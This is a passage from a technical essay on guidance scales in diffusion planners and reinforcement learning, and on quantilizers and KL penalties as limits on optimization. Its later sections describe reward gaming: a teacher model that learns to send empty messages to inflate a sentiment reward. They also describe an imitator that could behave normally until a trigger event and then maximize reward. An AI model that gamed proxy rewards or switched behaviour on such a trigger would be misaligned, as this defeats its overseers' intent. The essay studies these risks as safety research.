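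Jin and colleagues support the claim with a one-dimensional experiment in which the samples closely matched the predicted curves. The prior has clusters at −2.5 and 2.5, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and the reward is 0.1x. This case is favourable partly because the reward is linear, so scaling is right for either cluster taken alone. The better cluster's weight also happens to be close to the prior probability at which scaling has no error at a fork, which is about 0.30 for two outcomes with these rewards. The fork formula may not fully explain the match, because it is for a stochastic sampler and theirs is deterministic, but the match is still weak evidence for other priors and rewards.

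The experiments with image models support the weaker claim that w is a useful, though not necessarily calibrated, control over the strength of alignment. Increasing w improved performance on several kinds of reward without retraining, and values between 0 and 1 gave intermediate results.

Kim (2026), in *VGAS*, derives an effective inverse temperature for masked discrete diffusion. The method adds a reward gradient, multiplied by a scale γ, to the model's predictions for the masked positions. It also uses sequential Monte Carlo, copying the partly finished sequences whose estimated reward has risen most, with a selection temperature α. Guidance and selection both favour high reward, and Kim shows that the final samples follow a reward-tilted distribution with inverse temperature

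κγ + 1/α

up to an error factor. The constant κ describes how strongly the gradient estimate transmits the reward to the predictions. With γ = 0 the error disappears and the inverse temperature is exactly 1/α, in the limit of a large population.

The derivation assumes that the guidance's gradient estimate is bounded and on average close to κ times the true gradient, that the gradient changes smoothly as the sequence changes, and that the selection temperature stays fixed. Under these conditions, Kim bounds the logarithm of the error factor by a quantity that depends on how badly the assumptions fail, how much the model's other predictions shift when it fills in a position, and the length of the sequence.

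The bound is too loose to calibrate the guidance scale. For small γ, it shrinks in proportion to γ, but so does the effect of guidance (κγ times the reward), so weaker guidance does not guarantee a smaller relative error. The bound also grows with the length of the sequence. Kim acknowledges both limits and adds that the bound does not predict κ. One would have to estimate κ from samples and check that a single value describes them.

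The complete method also departs from the formula. It adjusts the selection temperature at every step according to the spread of the estimated rewards, because that spread fell by a factor of 3.7 to 27.7 during sampling. A sequence's total weight then depends on how its estimated reward changed along the way, not only on its final reward, so the target is generally not a reward-tilted distribution with a well-defined temperature. In a DNA design task, this version reached a median predicted activity of 7.33, compared with 6.84 for a fixed selection temperature.

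Kim also describes how to correct the selection weights for the guidance, as established particle methods do. The target is then the tilted distribution with inverse temperature 1/α for every γ, so the guidance scale does not affect the temperature.

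## What happens to return as the scale is raised?

In experiments, return usually rises with the guidance scale at first. On some tasks it keeps rising up to the largest scale tested, and on others it peaks and then falls. The average predicted return under the reward-tilted distribution cannot fall as β rises, so the tilt alone does not explain these falls. The sampler may not sample accurately from the tilted distribution, the predicted return may be wrong, or the planner may produce plans that are unlike those in its training data and that the robot cannot carry out.

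### A guarantee for single actions

*Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator* (Frans, Park and colleagues, 2025) applies classifier-free guidance to single actions instead of whole trajectories. Its system, CFGRL, has a guidance scale w that works like the Decision Diffuser's ω, so values above 1 extrapolate past the conditional prediction.

Their theory uses the advantage A(s, a), which is how much more return an action leads to than the data policy π₀ gets on average from the same state. They consider policies of the form

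π(a|s) ∝ π₀(a|s) f(A(s, a))

and prove that such a policy's expected return is at least as high as the data policy's whenever f is bounded, non-negative and non-decreasing. The proof has two steps.

1. In any state, f gives more weight to actions with a higher expected return. Two quantities that rise together cannot have a negative covariance, so the reweighted average is at least as high as the original one.
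2. If a policy's actions are at least this good in every state, its total return is at least as high too. This is the standard policy improvement theorem.

The exponential of the advantage is one such f if advantages have an upper limit. Raising f to a power w ≥ 0 gives another such function, so the tilted policy should do at least as well as the data policy at every w. Frans and colleagues note that this result assumes correct advantages and exact sampling.

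The theorem does not guarantee that a larger w beats a smaller one. Suppose that going left earns 1, while going right leads to a second choice between 0 and 1.8. The data policy chooses evenly both times, so going right earns it 0.9 on average. If we weight each action by exp(wA), the expected return is:

| w | Goes left | Takes the 1.8 after going right | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.95 |
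| 1 | 52% | 86% | 1.26 |
| 2.5 | 56% | 99% | 1.34 |
| 10 | 73% | almost 100% | 1.22 |
| without limit | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |

The return falls above about w = 2.5 because the advantages are calculated as if the data policy will make the later choices. After going right, that policy chooses badly half the time, so going right has a slightly lower advantage than going left, although the reweighted policy would hardly ever make the bad choice. The return falls even though the sampling is exact, the advantages are correct and every action comes from the data. Tilting whole trajectories by their return avoids this problem in a deterministic environment, because the return already includes the later choices.

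### Goal-reaching at three scales

Frans and colleagues tested CFGRL on 24 simulated navigation and manipulation tasks in which the robot must reach a given goal. They did not train a value function. Instead, they trained a policy to imitate the data, sometimes telling it a state that the recorded run later reached. By Bayes' rule, the policy that knows the goal is the data policy reweighted by the probability of reaching that goal later. The intended target at scale w is therefore

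π₀(a|s) p(goal | s, a)^w

If one action is twice as likely as another to lead to the goal, its relative weight doubles at w = 1 and increases eightfold at w = 3. So even with exact sampling, w would multiply the log probability of success, not the return.

These are success rates in per cent, with standard deviations across random seeds:

| Task | w = 0 | w = 1 | w = 3 | Seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
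| pointmaze-giant | 0 ± 0 | 4 ± 2 | 30 ± 10 | 8 |
| visual-cube-single | 1 ± 1 | 13 ± 7 | 37 ± 9 | 4 |
| pointmaze-teleport | 0 ± 1 | 46 ± 4 | 41 ± 8 | 8 |
| visual-cube-double | 0 ± 0 | 10 ± 4 | 7 ± 5 | 4 |

At w = 0 the policy does not receive the goal, so much of the gain from 0 to 1 comes from supplying the goal. The step from 1 to 3 is the better test of guidance. Over that step, success rose on 17 of the 24 tasks, stayed the same on four and fell on three.

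The two falls in the table may be due to chance. Based on the reported spreads, the falls are about 1.6 and 0.9 standard errors, whereas the two rises from w = 1 to w = 3 are about 7 and 4. A clearer fall occurred in a hierarchical version, where one policy picks intermediate subgoals, another picks actions to reach them, and guidance applies to both. On pointmaze-large, its success fell from 75 ± 6 at w = 1 to 57 ± 8 at w = 3, a drop of about five standard errors. Without subgoals, success in the same maze rose from 74 to 77. The hierarchical version may have done worse because a subgoal is a state, so extrapolating can put it somewhere the robot cannot go. But on humanoidmaze-medium, guidance raised the hierarchical version's success from 23 to 64.

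In finer sweeps, Frans and colleagues found that raising w gave stronger policies only "up to a divergence point". On the goal-reaching tasks, they think the declines probably happen because the policy moves too far from the data. This is plausible, but a curve of success against w cannot confirm it without a measure of how far the actions are from the data.

### A target that does not depend on the scale

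For tasks with numerical rewards, Frans and colleagues use a learned value function to label each recorded action "yes" if its advantage is zero or more and "no" otherwise. The function f is then always 1 or 0, and raising either to a positive power leaves it unchanged. The ideal target is therefore the data policy restricted to the "yes" actions for every w above 0. Frans and colleagues point this out, but report that varying w can still improve performance.

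As in the example of non-overlapping classes that Chidambaram and colleagues analysed, a larger w makes the finished actions gather at the far edge of the "yes" group instead of spreading across it as the target requires.

Whether a higher scale raises the return depends on where the best actions are. Suppose an action is a number a between −1 and 1, all values are equally common in the data, and positive values get a "yes".

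- If A = a, the best action is at the far edge. The average advantage rises from 0.5 under the target towards 1 as w grows.
- If A = sin(πa), the best action is at 0.5, and the edge is no better than average. The average advantage falls from 0.64 under the target towards 0.

The same sampling error improves the policy in one case and harms it in the other.

Learned networks add another source of error. Frans and colleagues compared one network for both the conditional and unconditional predictions with a separate network for each. The shared network generally performed and extrapolated better. With perfect predictions, the two designs would give identical results at every w, so part of w's effect depends on how the networks generalize.

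With yes-or-no labels, w cannot be an inverse temperature, because the distribution it is supposed to sharpen never changes. If return can rise with the scale while that distribution stays the same, a rising return curve is not good evidence that the scale is lowering a temperature, although this inference is common. To test for that, we would have to compare the samples with the tilted distribution.

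### Which scales worked best on D4RL

In their single-action experiments, with β fixed at 3, Lu and colleagues tried values of s from 1 to 10 on the locomotion tasks and from 1 to 4 in AntMaze. These are the values they chose for locomotion:

| Dataset | Source of the data | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-expert | Medium-level and expert policies | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Medium-replay | Many medium-level policies | 5 | 8 | 3 |
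| Medium | One medium-level policy | 10 | 10 | 8 |

In AntMaze the choices ranged from 1 to 4. Three of the 15 choices were the largest value tried, so the best scale for those tasks may be higher. Lu and colleagues chose s by running the policy in the task. If return is nearly flat around its peak, chance could determine which value scores highest, so small differences in the table may not be meaningful.

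All three robots needed the largest scale on the medium data. One interpretation is that expert data already contain good actions, so moderate guidance is enough to favour them and stronger guidance overshoots. In the medium data, the best actions are unusual, so the planner needs stronger guidance to reach them.

The medium-replay data also came from medium-level policies but needed smaller scales, so quality alone does not explain the difference. The spread of the data may matter more. When β is small, raising it by one unit raises the average return by roughly the variance of return under the prior. A single policy's actions probably vary less than those of many policies, so data from one policy would need a larger scale for the same improvement. We could test this by dividing the value estimates in each dataset by their typical spread within a state before training the guidance network.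 If spread is the reason, the best values of s should move closer together. Lu and colleagues' explanation, that the guidance network is not expressive enough, could also be true.

### A fall without a diffusion sampler

Qi, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *Policy Gradient Guidance Enables Test Time Control*, use the same kind of extrapolation without a diffusion model. They train a policy with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that learns by trial and error in the environment. The policy outputs a distribution over single actions directly. They combine it with a default policy π(a) that ignores the current state:

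π̂(a|s) ∝ π(a)^(1−γ) π(a|s)^γ

Raising γ makes the action depend more strongly on the state. This is connected to return only because training has already shaped π(a|s) to earn reward. Qi and colleagues trained with γ = 1.1 and then varied γ without retraining.

On CartPole, where the policy balances a pole by choosing between discrete actions, the score rose from 473 at γ = 1 to 500 at γ = 2 and stayed there up to γ = 20. On Acrobot, another task with discrete actions, a larger γ helped early in training but made almost no difference by the end. Tasks with continuous actions gave more varied results. The table shows average returns over five trained models after a million steps, with 95% confidence intervals:

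| Task | γ = 1 | γ = 1.05 | γ = 1.2 | γ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 614 ± 53 | 677 ± 29 | 657 ± 81 | 512 ± 81 |
| Walker2d | 2,296 ± 1,335 | 2,673 ± 918 | 3,509 ± 694 | 2,254 ± 1,765 |
| InvertedPendulum | 836 ± 105 | 897 ± 109 | 959 ± 69 | 995 ± 10 |

Walker2d has the most pronounced peak, but its intervals overlap. The Humanoid result is better supported because its intervals at γ = 1.05 and γ = 1.5 do not overlap.

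Return on Humanoid probably falls because extrapolation produces actions that were rare in training, and these lead to unfamiliar states. For example, if the default mean for a motor command is 0 and the state-dependent mean is 0.8, then γ = 1.5 gives a mean of 1.2. The fall cannot come from a diffusion sampler, since there is none. For continuous actions, both policies are Gaussians with the same covariance, so the formula gives another Gaussian whose mean we can calculate exactly. The guided policy also uses no return predictor at test time.

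With discrete actions, a larger γ can only concentrate the policy's probability on actions already available to it, which may be why CartPole's score levels off instead of falling. Qi and colleagues instead attribute the difference to task complexity. InvertedPendulum supports their view, because its actions are continuous and its return rose throughout. However, they tested continuous tasks only up to γ = 1.5, so its return could fall at higher scales. Training at γ = 1.1 also favours values near 1.1, so the position of the peak is weak evidence about the best scale for a policy trained without guidance.

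### Whole plans with inflated predictions

Ki, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Prior-Guided Diffusion Planning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, study planners that generate whole sequences of states. Several recent planners draw N plans without guidance and execute the one with the highest predicted value. N then controls how strongly the planner favours high predictions. If no two plans have the same prediction, the best of N has a KL divergence from the prior of

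ln N − (N − 1)/N

or 1.4 nats for N = 10 and 7.5 nats for N = 5,000.

In a large simulated maze, Ki and colleagues found that a single draw often missed the good routes. With N = 500 or 5,000, the planner tended to choose plans outside the data because their predicted values were inflated. The diffusion model had generated these plans without a gradient pushing them away from the data.

Rare errors become important when selection is strong. If one generated plan in a thousand is impossible to execute but has a higher predicted value than any executable plan, a planner that picks the best of N plans will choose an impossible one 1% of the time with N = 10, 39% with N = 500 and 99% with N = 5,000. Exact sampling from the tilted distribution has the same weakness at large β.

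Ki and colleagues' alternative, prior guidance, leaves the denoiser unchanged and learns which starting noise to give it. For each state, a small network outputs a Gaussian distribution over the starting noise. Training maximizes the predicted value minus α times that distribution's divergence from the standard Gaussian. If the sampler adds no fresh noise and maps each starting point to a different plan, the divergence between the two noise distributions equals the divergence between the resulting plan distributions, so the penalty can be calculated directly.

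This α resembles 1/β, but their main experiments use the KL divergence in the opposite direction, averaging over the prior instead of the new distribution. The best unrestricted distribution for that penalty is

p(τ) = α p₀(τ) / (c − V(τ))

where V is the predicted value and c is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. This is not an exponential tilt, so α does not set an inverse temperature.

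Prior guidance averaged 83.4 on AntMaze and 164.6 on Maze2D, compared with 79.9 and 158.5 for Ki and colleagues' version of a planner that selects the best of many plans. These results fit the idea that a penalty for leaving the data prevents some of the harm from inflated predictions, but they do not isolate the penalty's effect, because prior guidance also generates its plans differently.

An and Zhou (2026), in *DPDP*, apply the tilt to a smaller part of the problem. Their planner proposes a sequence of states, and a separate model chooses an action to reach the next one. DPDP keeps the proposed state and changes only how the planner chooses the action:

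p(a | s, g) ∝ p_I(a | s, g) [p_Q(a|s) / p_B(a|s)]^κ

Here g is the proposed next state, p_I is the planner's usual distribution over actions, p_Q is a policy trained to favour high predicted value, and p_B is the data policy. An and Zhou write κ as 1/β, so their β is the temperature. At κ = 0 the planner carries out the plan as in the data, and at κ = 1 the value-trained policy fully replaces the data policy. Values between 0 and 1 mix the two policies, and values above 1 would extrapolate past the value-trained one.

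An and Zhou point out that combining the models' scores on noised actions does not generally give the score of this target. One version of DPDP therefore adds Langevin steps to correct the samples, and another trains a single network towards the same target. Both versions raised the original planner's average return on locomotion, AntMaze and Maze2D, and they also beat the value-trained policy on AntMaze and Maze2D. Comparing the two versions over a range of κ could help identify sampler error, because they target the same distribution by different means.

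### Telling the causes apart

A return curve alone cannot tell us why return fell, but we can locate the problem by scoring the same plans in several ways. For this test, the planner should start from the same state at every scale, and the robot should follow each plan to the end without replanning. In a deterministic simulator, three comparisons are useful:

| Comparison | What a discrepancy indicates |
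|---|---|
| Predicted return of the guided plans, against that of the tilted distribution | Sampler error |
| Predicted return of a plan, against the true reward function applied to the same plan | Error in predicted return |
| True reward of the plan as written, against the return the robot earns by following it | A plan the robot cannot carry out, probably outside the data |

For the first comparison, we can approximate the tilted distribution by reweighting unguided plans, as long as β is not too large. A simpler check is whether the predicted return falls as the scale rises. If it does, the sampler must be causing the fall, because exact sampling from the tilted distribution cannot produce it. A rising predicted return does not show that the sampler is accurate, since overshooting can also raise it. In a random environment, the last comparison would also reflect plans that assume lucky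 outcomes.

Lu and colleagues used the same value function to compare contrastive with squared-error guidance, so errors in the value function alone cannot explain the gap in scores. Their two-dimensional examples remove this source of error, because there is no value to estimate.

The other experiments leave more than one explanation open. Best-of-N selection rules out an inaccurate guidance gradient, but in the maze the inflated predictions appeared together with plans outside the data. Scoring the selected plans with the maze's true reward function, and then trying to execute them, would separate the two. The fall in hierarchical CFGRL cannot come from a learned value function, because the method does not use one, but it could come from the sampler, from unreachable subgoals, or from advantages that describe the data policy instead of the improved one.

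These causes can also make each other worse. An inexact sampler can push a plan outside the data, where the return predictor is least reliable, and the inflated prediction then pulls the plan further out. Fixing any one cause might stop the fall in return even if the others contributed. One could test for this interaction by running a sampler with approximate guidance and one that corrects its samples, each with both the learned return predictor and the true reward function. If the correction improves return much more with the learned predictor than with the true reward, the two errors are reinforcing each other.

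## Does the scale run from imitation to maximization?

With an ideal sampler, raising β moves the planner continuously from imitation towards maximization, but the prior affects its behavior at both ends. At β = 0, the planner copies its demonstrators, including their pursuit of their own goals. As β grows without limit, it chooses the plan with the highest predicted return within the prior's support. There may be a better plan outside that support, or one within it that has a higher true return.

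### The two ends

A planner at β = 0 does not use return, but it can still behave in a strongly goal-directed way, as Diffuser did when it built towers without guidance. If nine in ten operators turned left at the fork because their charging dock was there, the unguided planner will head for the dock nine times in ten. If the operators had different goals, each sample will tend to follow one of them.

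β measures only the optimization that the planner adds to its data. Suppose the demonstrators already behaved like a more random policy tilted towards the same return with an inverse temperature of 2. The inverse temperatures of successive tilts add, so β = 0 relative to the data is β = 2 relative to the more random policy. The scale also extends below zero, where plans have lower average return than the data.

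At the other end, as the guidance scale grows without bound, the planner always chooses C from the earlier example, in which trajectories A, B and C have prior probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 and predicted returns 0, 1 and 2. A fourth trajectory with a return of 5 and a prior probability of zero would never appear. If C's true return were −1, the planner would still choose it, even though it would be the worst of the three. If several trajectories tied for the highest predicted return, the planner would choose among them in proportion to their prior probabilities, so some imitation would remain.

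A learned prior makes the upper end of the scale harder to locate. A sampler that starts from Gaussian noise usually gives every array a nonzero probability density, including plans that no robot could carry out. Suppose we add a trajectory D with a predicted return of 3 and a prior probability of 10⁻¹². The planner's choice converges to D as β increases, but at β = 10 it still picks C more than 99.9% of the time and appears to have converged already. D becomes as likely as C only at β = ln(10¹⁰), or about 23. The upper end therefore depends on the smallest probabilities in the prior, which the training data determine least well.

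### Measuring the distance travelled

The effect of a given β depends on the scale of the rewards and the spread of returns under the prior. Doubling every reward halves the β needed for the same distribution. When returns under the prior are Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the KL divergence of the tilted distribution from the prior is β²σ²/2. At β = 1, σ = 0.1 gives a divergence of 0.005 nats, which is almost pure imitation. With σ = 10, the divergence is 50 nats, and the average return under the tilted distribution is ten standard deviations above the prior's average.

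The KL divergence from the prior is a better common measure than βσ, which has no units but determines the divergence only for Gaussian returns or small β. The divergence doesn't change if we rescale rewards or record joint angles in degrees instead of radians, and it applies to planners that have no β. Lu gives the rule that discarding information about two random objects cannot increase the divergence between them, so the divergence for any feature of the plans, such as whether they turn right, is at most that of the whole plans. Another inequality in the notes bounds the change in any event's probability by √(KL/2). At β = 1 in the example, the divergence is 0.12 nats, so no event's probability can change by more than 25 percentage points.

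The same rule gives an upper bound on the divergence, which makes it easier to estimate. The finished plans are only part of a denoising run, so the divergence between them can't be larger than the divergence between whole runs, which we can calculate from the guidance push. Anyone running a stochastic sampler can record this bound while it generates plans.

KL measures how far a distribution has moved from the prior, but not whether the movement raised return. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) found that, per nat, reinforcement learning both gained reward and over-optimized more slowly than choosing the best of several samples. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, likewise says that reinforcement learning produces much higher divergence than sampling methods. Two systems at 10 nats may therefore have optimized by very different amounts. For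 a given prior and return function, the tilt gives the smallest divergence that could have produced a given mean return. Any divergence above that minimum was not needed to reach that return.

KL also ignores physical distance. In an example from Lu's notes, two distributions that each put all their probability on a different point have an infinite divergence, however close the points are. If the recordings are very repetitive, a harmless change in a joint angle could add many nats to the divergence.

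No fixed number of nats corresponds to maximization either. In the three-trajectory example, the divergence approaches 4.61 nats as β increases. For the Gaussian prior with a quadratic return considered earlier, it grows without limit, by about 1.15 nats for each tenfold increase in β once β is large.

### Best-of-n and quantilizers

Exponential tilting is one of several ways to move between imitation and maximization. Best-of-n sampling, which keeps the best of n plans, imitates at n = 1 and approaches the best plan in the support as n grows. Jessica Taylor's quantilizer chooses at random from the top fraction q of the prior, ranked by predicted return. It imitates at q = 1 and maximizes within the support as q approaches zero. *New paper* (2015), a summary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Taylor worked, describes the quantilizer as a compromise between a human and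 a maximizer.

In the three-trajectory example, we can set all three methods to give a mean return of 1.10:

| Method | P(A) | P(B) | P(C) | KL from the prior (nats) | Largest increase in any plan's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilt, β = 2.4 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 1.51 | 39 times |
| Best of 22 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 1.82 | 20 times |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 2.30 | 10 times |

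The tilt has the smallest divergence, as it must for a given mean return. The quantilizer has the largest divergence, but it increases no plan's probability by more than a factor of 1/q = 10, and it achieves the highest mean return possible under that limit. It does this by multiplying the probabilities of the best plans by 10, starting with the best, until the probabilities add up to one. A tilt under the same limit can go no higher than β = 1.31, where its mean return is only 0.44.

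*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) measures the degree of optimization with the earlier formula for best-of-n, which gives 2.14 nats for n = 22. The divergence in the table is lower because many of the draws here tie.

Uehara and colleagues call best-of-n the simplest way to steer a diffusion model, but highly inefficient when the reward is hard to optimize. By the formula, reaching 10 nats takes about 60,000 draws per plan. Needing so many draws makes it difficult to over-optimize by accident. Gradient guidance has no such limit, since a guidance scale of 100 takes no more computation than a scale of 1.

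### Bounds on harm

Suppose some plans cause harm that the return predictor misses. Let c(τ) be the harm from plan τ, never negative, and let R be the largest factor by which a planner increases any plan's probability. Then

E_p[c] = Σ p(τ)c(τ) ≤ R Σ p₀(τ)c(τ) = R E_p₀[c]

The expected harm is at most R times the expected harm from imitation. For a quantilizer, R is at most 1/q. For best-of-n, R is at most n, because a plan's chance of appearing among n draws is at most n times its prior probability. For a tilt, R is exp(βJ_max)/Z, where J_max is the highest predicted return in the support and Z is the normalizing constant.

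If C is the only harmful plan in the example, with a harm of 100, the expected harm is 1 under imitation, 39 under the tilt, 20 under best-of-22 and 10 under the quantilizer. The order of the last three reverses if B is the only harmful plan. The tilt then multiplies the expected harm under imitation by 3.5, best-of-22 by 7.8 and the quantilizer by 10. The quantilizer is the better choice when we fear that rare plans with very high predictions are harmful, or when we don't know which plans are harmful and want to limit the worst case.

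If we know only the divergence K, the guarantee is weaker. Let a set of harmful plans have probability ε under the prior and h under the planner. By Lu's rule, the divergence for the yes-or-no question of whether a plan is in this set is at most K:

h ln(h/ε) + (1 − h) ln((1 − h)/(1 − ε)) ≤ K

The terms h ln h and (1 − h) ln(1 − h) add up to at least −ln 2, and −(1 − h) ln(1 − ε) is never negative. Rearranging gives

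h ≤ (K + ln 2) / ln(1/ε)

With K = 1.51, this bound allows the probability of a one-in-a-hundred harm to rise to 48% and that of a one-in-a-million harm to rise to 16%. The quantilizer with q = 0.1 limits these probabilities to 10% and 0.001%. Limiting the divergence alone therefore protects poorly against rare disasters, because the bound falls only logarithmically as ε shrinks. If harms have no upper limit, expected harm can also be unlimited, unless very large harms are exponentially rare in the data.

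When predicted returns are bounded, a tilt with a fixed β is safer than its divergence suggests. At β = 2.4, it raises the probability of a one-in-a-million harm to at most 0.004%. This limit does not hold if the predictor's output has no upper bound.

The bounds apply to whole plans sampled once, but planners usually replan. A planner that quantilizes twice with q = 0.1 can make a pair of choices up to 100 times more probable, and after 20 rounds the limit is 10²⁰. MIRI reports Taylor's finding that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Best-of-n has the same problem. An exact tilt avoids it in a deterministic environment if every plan ends at the same final timestep.

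### The case for a moderate scale

These bounds suggest stopping partway between imitation and maximization. The first gains in return require the fewest nats of divergence from the base distribution, and a predictor's errors matter most among the plans it rates highest, where training examples are scarce. MIRI's summary gives the example of a system that has to cure cancer and finds that it can lower cancer rates by increasing deaths from another illness. Such a plan might score very well, but it would be very unlikely under the base distribution, so a quantilizer would rarely choose it.

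*How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) works out when stopping partway between imitation and maximization has the best guarantee. Suppose true performance is the predicted return plus a hidden term that is never positive and averages at least −k in the demonstrations. By the bound above, a quantilizer's true performance is at least its predicted return minus k/q. Building on Taylor's proof, Carey shows that no other strategy can guarantee higher true performance.

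For the three trajectories, the best q depends on k. Always choosing C gives the best guarantee when k is below 0.01, q = 0.1 does when k is between 0.01 and 0.11, and imitation does when k is above 0.11. At k = 0.05, for example, the quantilizer guarantees 0.60, imitation 0.06, and always choosing C −3. The best exponential tilt, at β of about 0.3, guarantees 0.064, hardly more than imitation. The worst-case argument for moderation therefore supports quantilizers much more strongly than a moderate β. The main advantage of a moderate β is that it changes the average plan as little as possible for the return it gains.

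Carey's result depends on the hidden part having an upper limit. If it can be good without limit but bad only up to a point, either imitation or full maximization has the best guarantee, and everything between is worse. If it has no limit in either direction, only imitation has a guarantee. Moving away from the data can do harm by removing good behaviour as well as by adding bad behaviour. For example, the tilt at β = 2.4 cuts A, the lowest-return plan, from 90% to 29%, but a slow plan like A might keep a motor from overheating. The blog post *when to use quantilization* argues that fully general, autonomous tasks are best modelled with no limit in either direction, so only imitation would have a guarantee for them.

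Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with misleading proxy rewards. In one, a hopping robot was rewarded for leaning forward, although its real task was to stay up and travel. In all three, a reinforcement learning agent earned a high proxy reward but did badly at the real task, where quantilizers did better. The quantilizer with q = 0.01 also clearly beat the imitator at hopping, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks.

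The amount of data may explain part of this. The top 1% of the 3,835 hopping demonstrations is about 38 recordings, but only nine and four for the other tasks. The theory did not predict the ranking, because quantilizers did not help in the pinball game, the one task where the hidden part had an upper limit.

*Quantilizers and Generative Models*, another blog post, doubts that filtering a learned model is worthwhile, because the model becomes more dangerous as filtering makes it more powerful, and even a small amount of optimization takes many samples. A commenter replies that the aim is to be safer than systems that do not start from human behaviour, in cases where the data are safe and light filtering is enough. *Embedded Agency* (2019) warns that adjusting q seems to improve performance while the risk increases, until the system fails, possibly suddenly. The same warning would apply to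 β, because predicted return keeps rising with β whatever happens to the true return.

### When the prior is a learned imitator

All the bounds compare the planner with its prior. If the prior imitates the demonstrators imperfectly, a planner can stay close to the prior while doing things no demonstrator would do. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that this makes a KL penalty an unreliable safeguard for advanced systems.

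Their first point is that training an imitator keeps the divergence small in one direction, KL(demonstrator‖imitator). This penalizes the imitator for missing things the demonstrator does, but only weakly discourages it from occasionally doing something the demonstrator never does. If the demonstrator never presses a certain button and the imitator presses it once in a thousand times, the training divergence is only about 0.001 nats. A controller that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the demonstrator.

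After training only on straight trajectories, Diffuser generated V-shaped ones, a harmless example of behaviour that never occurred in the data. It did this without guidance, when its divergence from the learned prior is zero. Because the model can combine old pieces into new plans, a low β gives less assurance that its behaviour will stay within what demonstrators would do.

The second point is a theorem about an idealized Bayesian imitator that considers every computable explanation of the demonstrations and gives more weight to explanations that are shorter programs.

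1. Take any explanation of the demonstrator's behaviour, and alter it to say "behave this way until event E happens, then maximize reward".
2. If E has never happened, the altered program fits the data exactly as well as the original.
3. If the alteration adds Δ bits to the program, the altered version has at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the original.
4. Once E happens, a controller can follow the reward-maximizing part at a total divergence of no more than Δ bits, or 0.69Δ nats, for the rest of its life.

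If both E and the reward function are simple to describe, Δ is small. The bound doesn't depend on how the demonstrators would have behaved after E. More data helps only by using up the simple events that have not yet happened, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly.

An experiment with the language model Mixtral tested part of the argument. One copy of the model played a student, and another, trained by reinforcement learning, played a teacher whose reward was the positive sentiment of the student's replies. The teacher's total divergence from the original model was capped at 10 nats in some runs and 20 in others. Under the 20-nat cap, the teacher learned to send empty messages. The student then gave empty replies, which the sentiment model scored as neutral, at 0.5 out of 1.

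Most of the divergence came from the first few silences. After that, the original model predicted more silence, so continuing added almost no divergence. With a limit of 10 nats, the teacher could not force silence throughout, but it still used nearly all 10 trying. GPT-3.5 judged the original model's teaching better in 85% of comparisons with the 10-nat version and 89% with the 20-nat version.

Cohen and colleagues note that e¹⁰ is about 22,000, and doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing in reply to a student. If they are right, the trained teacher is probably further from human conversation than from the imitator. The comparison is rough, because a teacher that fell silent in only some conversations could stay within 10 nats of data where silence was rarer than one in 22,000. They also acknowledge that the idealized imitator is unrealistic,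 and that the experiment does not confirm the link between near-maximal reward and simple behaviour, because silence was simple for reasons unrelated to its high reward.

The experiment also shows that we should track the total divergence in nats rather than the divergence per timestep. For a fixed total, longer conversations had at least as large a share of silent replies, although their divergence per word was lower. Behaviour can therefore change completely even when the divergence per timestep is small.

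### How far the objection applies to planners

The theorem shows that a bad policy exists within a given divergence, but not that a tilt will select it. If the imitator gives the bad behaviour a probability of e⁻²⁰, and the behaviour raises predicted return by G, the tilt makes it likely only when βG approaches 20. Suppose the gain is 0.1 per timestep and β = 1. Over a 32-step plan, G is 3.2 and the behaviour remains very unlikely, but over 200 steps G reaches 20. Short plans therefore offer some protection as long as the return predictor doesn't count rewards beyond the end of the plan, though many predictors do. If the imitator instead gives the behaviour a probability of one in a thousand, βG only has to approach 6.9.

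A stricter penalty may not make optimization any safer at a given KL divergence. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) used a second reward model to stand in for true preferences and found that, at a given divergence, a KL penalty increased the proxy reward but did not measurably increase the true reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* states instead that a higher penalty reduces over-optimization at a given divergence, but may require more training steps. The 2022 result comes from one experimental setup, so they could both be right in different settings. If the 2022 result is typical, a penalty helps mainly by limiting divergence, and stopping training early would work about as well.

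*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar rise and fall in methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. It measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's text, and fitted the curve d(a − b ln d), where d is the square root of the divergence and a and b are constants. Under this formula, the gain falls to zero when the divergence reaches e², or about 7.4, times its value at the peak. The constants differ between models and datasets, so the formula does not give a safe divergence in nats for a planner.

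Cohen and colleagues propose changing the prior instead of the penalty. Their pessimistic imitator keeps every plausible model of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to it. If the true model is among them, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator would. A policy's divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from the demonstrator, so limiting divergence from the imitator also limits divergence from the demonstrator. Where the models disagree, the imitator's probabilities add up to less than one, and the system asks a human for help with the remaining probability.

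Nobody yet knows how to compute this imitator efficiently. For a diffusion planner, a rough version might be to train several denoisers on the same recordings and reject any plan to which one of them assigns very low probability. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble could be progress, but where catastrophe is possible, they are reluctant to endorse one without a strong argument that it covers all the plausible explanations. Denoisers trained on the same data may make the same mistakes. The filter would also reject some of Diffuser's useful new combinations, since a denoiser that has learned two recorded routes separately can assign low probability to a plan that joins them.

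## Is there a value at which behaviour changes abruptly?

If the return is bounded and plans have a finite length, the tilted distribution does not change abruptly at any finite value of β. But it can change over such a narrow range of β that the change would look abrupt to anyone testing only a few values.

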